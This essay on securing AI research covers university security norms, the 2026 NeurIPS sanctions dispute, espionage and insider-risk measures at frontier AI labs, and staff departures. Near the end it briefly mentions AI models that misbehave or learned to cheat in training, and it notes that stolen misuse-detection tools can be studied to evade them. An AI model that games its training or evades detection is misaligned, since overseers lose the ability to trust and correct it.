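In April 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a study of how to secure British AI research, led by its security centre with academics from Cardiff University. DIGIT's *UK's AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds* calls it the first study of its kind to focus on AI. According to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), the study found that awareness of the risks varied across universities and researchers lacked incentives to follow the existing guidance. Cardiff's account includes no count of how many academics ignore the guidance, so these findings are best treated as informed judgement rather than measurement.

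The judgement is plausible. Universities reward publication, but an academic who spends two days checking a partner loses that time, and loses the paper too if the check finds a problem. The benefit goes to somebody else. The study also found that academics had to do this work without a clear view of current threats, and struggled to predict how others might misuse their results.

According to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, AI research has particular appeal to hostile states because it often uses sensitive datasets and because someone who steals a tool for detecting misuse can study it to find ways around it.

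The study made thirteen recommendations. Those for government and its funding bodies include:

- regular guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk partners
- more money for the Research Collaboration Advice Team, the government unit that helps academics to check partners
- grants that pay for research security work
- a classified map of AI research in universities, which TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* also reported

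Universities should give new staff and research students accredited security training as a condition of grant funding. Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security* also recommends standardised risk reviews before researchers publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* mentions a long-term strategy on cultural and structural barriers.

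Paying for checks addresses the incentive problem most directly, because it compensates whoever does them. A list of risky institutions would save the most effort. MI5 publicly named CGTRI 17 months after the study called for regular guidance of that kind. Compulsory training is cheap and easy to count, but it is based on the assumption that researchers don't know the rules.

Risk reviews before publication are the most doubtful of these proposals. Work on hiding messages or evading detection may deserve review, but most AI papers build on methods that others already have. A reviewer would also need to know the field well enough to see what a paper adds. AI researchers post drafts online within days, so an author could lose credit after even a month's delay.

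### The case for openness

Since President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 in 1985, the default in American policy has been that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control, the government should classify the work. The exemption in export law for research intended for publication follows the same principle. Officials must identify dangerous research, so academics don't have to guess what is restricted.

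The National Science Foundation has asked JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, whether keeping fundamental research open still makes sense. In 2019 JASON said it did. It accepted that some foreign governments were behaving badly, but thought universities could handle most of the problem as a matter of research integrity, with full disclosure of outside commitments. A second report, in 2024, advised the NSF against keeping a comprehensive list of sensitive fields and favored judging topics and projects as they arose.

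One argument for keeping research open is that closing it off harms the country that does it, and that harm has probably grown. Corresponding authors based in China wrote 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). In the 1980s American scientists could expect to share more research than they received, but a country that cuts itself off from Chinese computer science now loses access to a great deal of work.

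Chinese and American AI research is already separating. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from 25 years and found that joint work peaked in 2019, with collaboration now forming a separate cluster around each country. The timing is consistent with an effect of the China Initiative, but also of the pandemic that followed. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Another American professor said his department now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. The studies of funding and citations after 2018 found losses on both sides.

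JASON's argument for open science is strongest for finished results. It is much weaker for failed experiments, unreleased code and long laboratory stays, which can help one partner without reaching the public. The argument also assumes that both sides share, but a partner whose government restricts data or travel may take part in open science without returning much. Both points are reasons to examine what else the partners exchange, but not to restrict papers.

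### NeurIPS and the sanctions list

In March 2026 NeurIPS, the machine learning conference whose papers many studies use to count elite researchers, showed how easily a rule can miss its target. Its foundation is American and must obey US sanctions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference announced in a handbook on 23 March that it couldn't provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities.

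The handbook linked to a Treasury Department search tool that covers several lists. The strictest bars Americans from almost all dealings with the people and companies on it. Another mainly stops Americans from buying shares in certain Chinese companies, including Huawei and the AI company SenseTime. Anyone who followed the link would have concluded that everyone on the lists was banned. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected, and The Wire China reported that the ban seemed to extend to their co-authors.

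Researchers in several countries objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a listed institution, refused to review papers. Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, told The Transmitter (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026) that the policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, asked whether the organisers had even sought an exemption from the Treasury. There was a precedent for doing so, since in 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries.

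According to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged members not to submit papers to the conference. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding scholars to attend, according to its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March. It also said that papers at the 2026 conference would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its projects.

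NeurIPS withdrew the wording the same day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The ban had lasted four days, but the Chinese association kept its penalties. Some researchers in China told The Wire China that they or their colleagues were hesitating to submit because they feared seeming "politically incorrect" at home. Chinese scientific bodies also began asking the organisers of domestic conferences how to compete.

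The split is only partial. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to speak on the main stage. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first scholar to give such an invited talk while working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute. It isn't clear how many Chinese researchers stayed away.

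The original rule was counterproductive as a way of limiting the spread of AI capability. When Huawei's researchers publish at NeurIPS, everyone else learns from their work, while the company gets only reviewers' comments and some prestige. Its staff can read the other papers whether or not they publish there.

The corrected rule isn't very clear either. The institutional eligibility section of the later NeurIPS (2026) conference handbook is one line referring authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines". An author at a Chinese company would need a lawyer to work out whether to submit.

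### Five norms compared

Universities could adopt several rules without a new law. The table compares five, using the earlier cases. Its judgements are estimates, since nobody seems to have tested these norms against each other.

| Norm | Where it would help | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare all paid foreign work | Secret part-time contracts like those the NSF published | Unpaid co-authors, and people prepared to lie | Many forms about harmless work |
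| Name the final funder | Projects like Helen's | A funder that hides behind another body | Delay, and partners who don't know |
| Share a register of partners | The second university that meets the same front | A front with a new name | One wrong entry harms a partner everywhere |
| Review projects, not nationalities | A tool built to an unknown client's specification | A harmless topic with a hidden purpose | Experts' time |
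| Give confidential advice without penalty | Someone in the GE engineer's position | Anyone who means to steal | Some minor breaches go unpunished |

American law already requires declarations from people with federal grants. Extending the duty to all academic staff would cover privately funded researchers and consulting for companies. American universities have a financial reason to want this, since three of them each paid between $300,000 and $700,000 or more in 2024 for not disclosing researchers' foreign funding, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Huawei had funded one of the researchers.

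AI researchers already have something close to such a system. Everyone who submits to or reviews for NeurIPS must keep a public profile that lists their affiliations, including part-time consulting, and an author with an out-of-date profile risks rejection. The rule is meant to stop people from reviewing their friends' papers, but it also treats all countries alike, covers company staff as well as professors, and has a penalty that authors care about. It doesn't require people to disclose who paid for the work or how much, and it probably shouldn't require them to do so publicly, because a list of well-connected consultants would be useful to a false recruiter.

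Naming the final funder would have been the most direct protection against CGTRI. A university could ask a foreign co-author for the funding body, the grant number and the name of anyone who receives reports before publication. Knowing who receives reports matters because much of what a hidden funder gains is early results and failed experiments. The same norm would apply to consulting. The American centre warns about expert networks, companies that connect specialists with paying clients, because they can conceal the real client. Some sent defence contractors' staff questions whose answers would have revealed export-controlled information. The norm is easy to follow when the partner knows the answer, but an honest junior researcher may not know who is funding a grant, so universities would need to treat "I don't know" as a reason to look further, not as a refusal.

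A shared register saves the most work. If 50 universities each deal with the same 200 foreign partners and a proper check takes one day, they would spend 10,000 days checking separately but only 200 together, plus the time to keep the entries current. A mistake in the register could affect every university that uses it, so partners would need a way to see and challenge their entries. The NeurIPS episode shows this risk, because the organisers relied on somebody else's list without checking what each entry meant. A register of facts, such as owners, past funders and military ties, would be safer than a list of banned names.

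Reviewing projects takes more skill than screening researchers by nationality, but it spares most people scrutiny. Reviewers could ask whether an ordinary funder would pay for the work, whether the partner gets code or data that won't be published, and whether someone outside the project has specified what to build. These questions apply equally to partners in Shanghai, Riyadh or Paris. In 2024 the NSF introduced a process along these lines, called TRUST, which covers a researcher's current posts and funding, past failures to disclose, and foreseeable security uses of the project. British vetting of foreign researchers still depends partly on nationality, since citizens of the EU, the United States and several other countries are exempt.

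Confidential advice would matter most to people who have already made a small mistake. The American centre tells academics to report suspicions to the FBI, among others. A professor who has accepted an envelope of cash at a dinner has good reason not to do so, and many scientists of Chinese origin were afraid of investigators even when they had done nothing wrong.

Aviation addressed a similar problem in the 1970s by letting American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that could suspend their licence. The regulator generally waives the penalty if the breach was accidental and the pilot reported it within ten days. A university version could forgive an undeclared trip, fee or gift if the researcher came forward before anyone asked. It couldn't cover copying files or selling secrets, because a thief could otherwise gain protection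 by reporting a minor gift while hiding the theft.

The adviser would have to have no power to prosecute or dismiss academics. One candidate in the United States is the SECURE Center, an independent body outside government that the NSF set up to help universities with research security. Britain's Research Collaboration Advice Team is part of a ministry, so academics might find it harder to believe a promise of confidentiality.

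## Rules and norms for AI laboratories

Universities publish most of what they learn and need to protect only a small part, but frontier labs depend on methods they keep secret. No American law sets out how these labs must protect what their staff know, so each lab makes its own rules. Most of what outsiders know about those rules comes from press reports in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI found a recorder hidden in a conference room.

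### How strangers approach lab staff

The Google engineer who met a suspected spy at a New York gym had little evidence against her. She had claimed to come from near his home town and suggested lunch near his hotel, but she doesn't seem to have asked about his work. He reported her because something "felt off", and a second person confirmed his account to The New York Times, according to Prokerala. If she was a spy, she had probably prepared, since a home town is easy to find online and a good way to start a friendship.

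A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, which use romance or sex to win a target's trust, had nearly doubled in a year. The estimate came without totals, so the rise could be from five cases to ten. Staff also tend to report more cases once someone has warned them.

The best-known case involves an executive, Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip designer Nvidia. In November 2026 he admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that American officials believe the MSS recruited her and that she passed information to Beijing. China denies this, Jensen Huang has told House committee leaders that he doesn't believe she was a spy, and Nvidia's board doesn't think the affair exposed company secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune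 that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. He recommends giving colleagues a way to step in.

States can also place their own people in AI laboratories. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, warned investors that it expected to remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Some of these applicants may only want a salary. North Korea, for example, has placed many remote IT workers in American companies under stolen identities, largely to earn money for the state.

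Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could pressure people after it had hired them. Knowing their weaknesses makes this easier. The opinion article *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) reports that Igor D'iu, whom prosecutors accuse of stalking Palantir staff for Russia, had a notebook with ten employee addresses and a written assessment of the employees' strengths and weaknesses.

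### What the labs do

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. The company has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. Vetting should catch a false name or a hidden employer, but it is less useful against people who join honestly and change later. Both Ding and Alfozan had real careers that a background check would have confirmed.

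Labs also limit who can go where. Constantin reports that other Meta staff can't enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

Need-to-know projects also restrict what researchers can discuss with colleagues. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that when OpenAI was developing its o1 model, team members had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office space. If a lab has 20 valuable insights and each researcher knows only three, a departing researcher can take only three.

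Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal. This prevents anyone from copying the datasets alone.

Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious behaviour in its logs. *Facade*, a 2024 paper by Google researchers, describes how the system learns what normal access looks like and flags actions that don't fit a person's role and colleagues. The system was already running when Ding began copying files in 2022. Much of what he took concerned the systems he worked on, which may be why nobody noticed. A system that looks for unusual access will struggle to detect an engineer who takes home material he needs to read for his job.

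Labs also advise staff on their personal conduct. OpenAI's security briefings describe old Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats, in which agents turned up at hotel rooms with champagne. Labs tell employees to use privacy screens on public transport, wipe whiteboards before the cleaners arrive and be careful about wearing company-branded clothes. This year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have issued advice that includes avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars.

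Some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Such a policy would be hard to defend in California, where the law forbids employers to discriminate by sex or marital status, and it would not have covered married men such as Jensen Huang.

AI companies are hiring former intelligence and police officers to run all this. Ma gives counts that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforce data.

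| Counterintelligence hires | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The jobs are also becoming more senior. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator with three years' experience, but its latest advert requires eight years and a US security clearance, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). The counts show that the labs are worried, but not whether the new staff have caught anyone.

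### What gets past these measures

| Measure | What it hinders | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before hiring | False identities and hidden employers | Someone whom a recruiter finds later |
| Restricted rooms and need-to-know projects | Overheard conversations, and one person learning everything | Anyone on the project |
| Access that needs several people | Copying a dataset alone | What each person remembers |
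| Monitoring of logs | Unusual reading or copying | Documents that the person's job requires, or photographs of a screen |
| Advice about strangers | Elicitation and honey traps | Anyone who welcomes the offer |

These measures help against theft and careless talk, but they don't replace ordinary computer security. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) describes a report that found both companies under-protected against state-backed hackers, who may not need to approach any researcher.

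None of these measures prevents a resignation. A researcher can leave without taking any files and join a developer in Beijing, Riyadh or Paris the following week. Need-to-know rules help here because they limit what the researcher learned before leaving.

### The government's offer of help

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and spies quickly, but one paragraph covers the security of the labs. It gave the defence and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include:

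- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which a team attacks AI systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research
- better protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's analysis, describes the effort as voluntary.

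Government help with vetting could be valuable, because an agency may know about an applicant's contact with a foreign service that no private background check would find. It also raises a fairness problem. A defence contractor's employee who is refused a clearance normally gets reasons and can appeal. The public text of NSPM-11 sets up nothing similar for lab staff, so a lab could reject someone because of a warning the applicant never hears about. A classified annex may go further.

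On 8 December the NSA confirmed that it was working with AI labs against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In the statement Lotz quotes, the agency didn't name the labs or mention vetting. Some technology executives say such help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*).

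Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, suggests in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that some labs might not accept the oversight that traditional defence companies work under. Labs can also change their own commitments. A critic claims in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic quietly dropped a promise of strong protection against insiders from its safety policy.

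In *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026), former FBI officials say that technology firms and government officials sometimes played down or suppressed suspected espionage to protect business. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argues in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (2026) that Congress should find out whether other key companies are at risk without knowing it, and push both companies and the government to improve their defences. As a modest first step, labs could tell one another when states approach their staff, since a recruiter who fails with a Google engineer can try someone at Anthropic next.

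### When someone leaves

Trade-secret law protects a secret method even if the person who took it only memorized it, though such cases are hard to prove. A lab can show a jury 1,255 uploaded files, but it can rarely show that a foreign competitor chose a training method because of something a new colleague said.

Courts can't do much before a departing researcher misuses trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may put conditions on someone's new job if there is evidence that the person is likely to misuse secrets, but not merely because of what the person knows. Some states let an employer argue that a former employee would inevitably use its secrets in a similar job, but California's courts have rejected that argument.

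Confidentiality agreements can cover more than trade secrets, but California also limits them. In 2020 an appeal court there refused to enforce terms so broad that they effectively barred a former employee from working in his field. A narrow agreement that names particular projects is more likely to be enforced, and it also makes clear what the researcher must keep confidential.

Non-compete agreements stop employees from joining a rival for a set period after they resign. California has refused to enforce them against employees since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 this has applied to agreements signed in other states too. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had non-competes of six months or a year, during which the company kept paying them.

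Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for the same performance every eight months on average. If that rate continues, a researcher who has to wait six months before changing employers will arrive with methods that need about 1.7 times as much computing power as the latest ones, or about 2.8 times as much after a year. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so after a year's wait, most of what a researcher from an American laboratory knows about specific methods could be older than what a Chinese employer already uses. The researcher's tacit knowledge would still be useful.

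A Californian lab could get some of this benefit by giving departing staff the option to stay employed for several months on full pay, without access to research. As employees, they couldn't work for a competitor during that time. The offer would mainly attract people in no hurry to start a new job, and a state that badly wanted someone could outbid it.

Non-competes and court orders are also weak against a foreign state. ASML won an $845 million judgment against XTAL, a company that former ASML staff had founded, but the engineer behind XTAL has continued to work in Beijing.

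A cheaper measure is to check the file-transfer logs of everyone who resigns, whatever their nationality or next employer. Google didn't check Ding's until it received a tip. Such checks wouldn't catch someone who took only what they remembered, but they would have caught Ding.

### Reasons to stay

Labs already spend heavily to keep staff, mostly through shares that employees come to own over several years. Prosecutors say Alfozan told a Saudi royal that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until he owned his shares. This incentive to stay weakens once a company's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do, because staff can sell the shares they already own.

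Pay doesn't keep every researcher at a lab. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left over the company's military contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a safety researcher, gives a similar account of leaving after he tried to stop the company's Pentagon deal from the inside. Neither left for a foreign state, but any employer could then recruit them, so a lab that wants to keep its know-how has a practical reason to take such objections seriously.

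The largest effort to pay experts to stay put began after the Soviet Union collapsed. A centre in Moscow and a sister centre in Kyiv paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The centres sent the money directly to the scientists, tax-free, at a time when their institutes often paid little or late.

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether Western money of this kind worked. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists and found that about 20% would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it. This is encouraging, but people who say they would consider such a job may never take one, and scientists who won grants may have had better prospects anyway.

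Ina Ganguli made a cleaner comparison in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017). The financier George Soros funded a separate programme that gave grants of about $500 to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists who met a publication threshold. By comparing scientists just above and below the threshold, Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled publications and made recipients more likely to stay in research. The effect was large because the scientists had so little money.

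American auditors were more critical. In 2001 the General Accounting Office reported that scientists paid by the centres could keep their jobs at weapons institutes, and that nobody monitored their work there. In 2008 the same office, by then called the Government Accountability Office, found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 participants in a related Energy Department programme claimed no weapons experience. Officials at several institutes said the money helped them recruit young scientists, nearly the opposite of what the programme was meant to do.

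A $500 grant like those given to Soviet scientists won't keep a senior AI researcher at a frontier lab. State offers aren't especially large by the industry's standards. A Qiming signing bonus of $420,000 to $700,000 is about one or two years' pay for one of the labs' better-paid security investigators. The Soviet evidence is more useful for deciding whom to help. The grants made the most difference to people who had lost their income, whereas labs concentrate their retention money on stars, who have plenty of choices at home. The nearest equivalents in AI are researchers who have just lost a job or a visa, or whose start-up has failed. A few months' pay, help with immigration or an introduction to another domestic employer might do more for them than a larger bonus would do for a star. Auditors would probably find some waste in that too, since most of these researchers would never have gone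 abroad.

### Slower research

Keeping projects separate stops useful conversations as well as leaks. Wang, Feng and Sun's study of hiring found that the workers who brought the most to new employers came from companies with few layers of management, where people worked on projects from start to finish. Dividing up the work should therefore reduce what departing researchers can pass on, but it may also remove part of what made the lab good.

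If secrecy rules slow a lab's research by 10%, the lab loses a little over a month of progress each year, so the rules are worthwhile only if they delay rivals by more than that. They probably don't for an insight that a rival would have found independently in a few weeks, but they may for a method like o1's, which OpenAI kept quiet for about ten months. Nobody outside the labs has the data to measure the slowdown or the delay, but the comparison suggests that strict secrecy for a few projects is better than moderate secrecy for everything.

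### Suspicion by nationality

After Alfozan's arrest, a conservative American website ran Sexton's (2026) *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* In the Los Angeles Times article *China's spy network in the Golden State*, Winton and Jarvie (2026) report that some experts think California's large Chinese population makes it easier for spies to blend in. That may be true, but it doesn't help a lab identify a spy on its staff. Screening by country would also miss some spies. Dorfman and Cadell note that American allies, including France and Israel, have long spied in Silicon Valley too.

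Special scrutiny of foreign-born staff could even spread the knowledge it is meant to protect. As an invented example, take a lab with 2,000 researchers, 1,000 of them born abroad, including two spies. If the lab puts all its foreign-born staff under special scrutiny and 5% of them resign in protest or fear, about 50 people leave, nearly all of them innocent. Each can lawfully take everything they remember to a new employer, and some will return to their home countries. That could easily be a greater loss than the two spies would have caused. Surveys of Chinese-origin scientists during the China Initiative suggest the fear is real.

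Federal law also bans most employers from discriminating by national origin. Rules based on access avoid this problem because everyone who can read the training code faces the same checks.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information. All three dispute this. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a rule written to stop leaks to foreign governments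 also gives a company a reason to dismiss people who talk to its critics.

Exit terms can have the same effect. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they already owned. The company dropped the terms after the report. Such agreements do not stop a researcher from privately explaining a training method to a foreign recruiter.

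The 2016 trade secrets act lets people confidentially reveal a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or inside the company. Neither law protects conversations with outside evaluators, so a lab that wants to allow them has to do so in its own rules. It could name the organisations that staff may speak to and list the subjects that remain off limits.

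That list could be fairly short. Foreign recruiters would probably most like to know about training methods, which Buck, the outsider who estimated the value of inside information, considered the least important kind of information for safety. A lab could keep those methods secret and still let staff discuss test results, security failures and how its models misbehave. These topics sometimes overlap with training methods, because explaining why a model learned to cheat may require describing the tasks that trained it. An evaluator who signs the same confidentiality terms as an employee can hear those details, but also becomes another person a foreign service has reason to approach.
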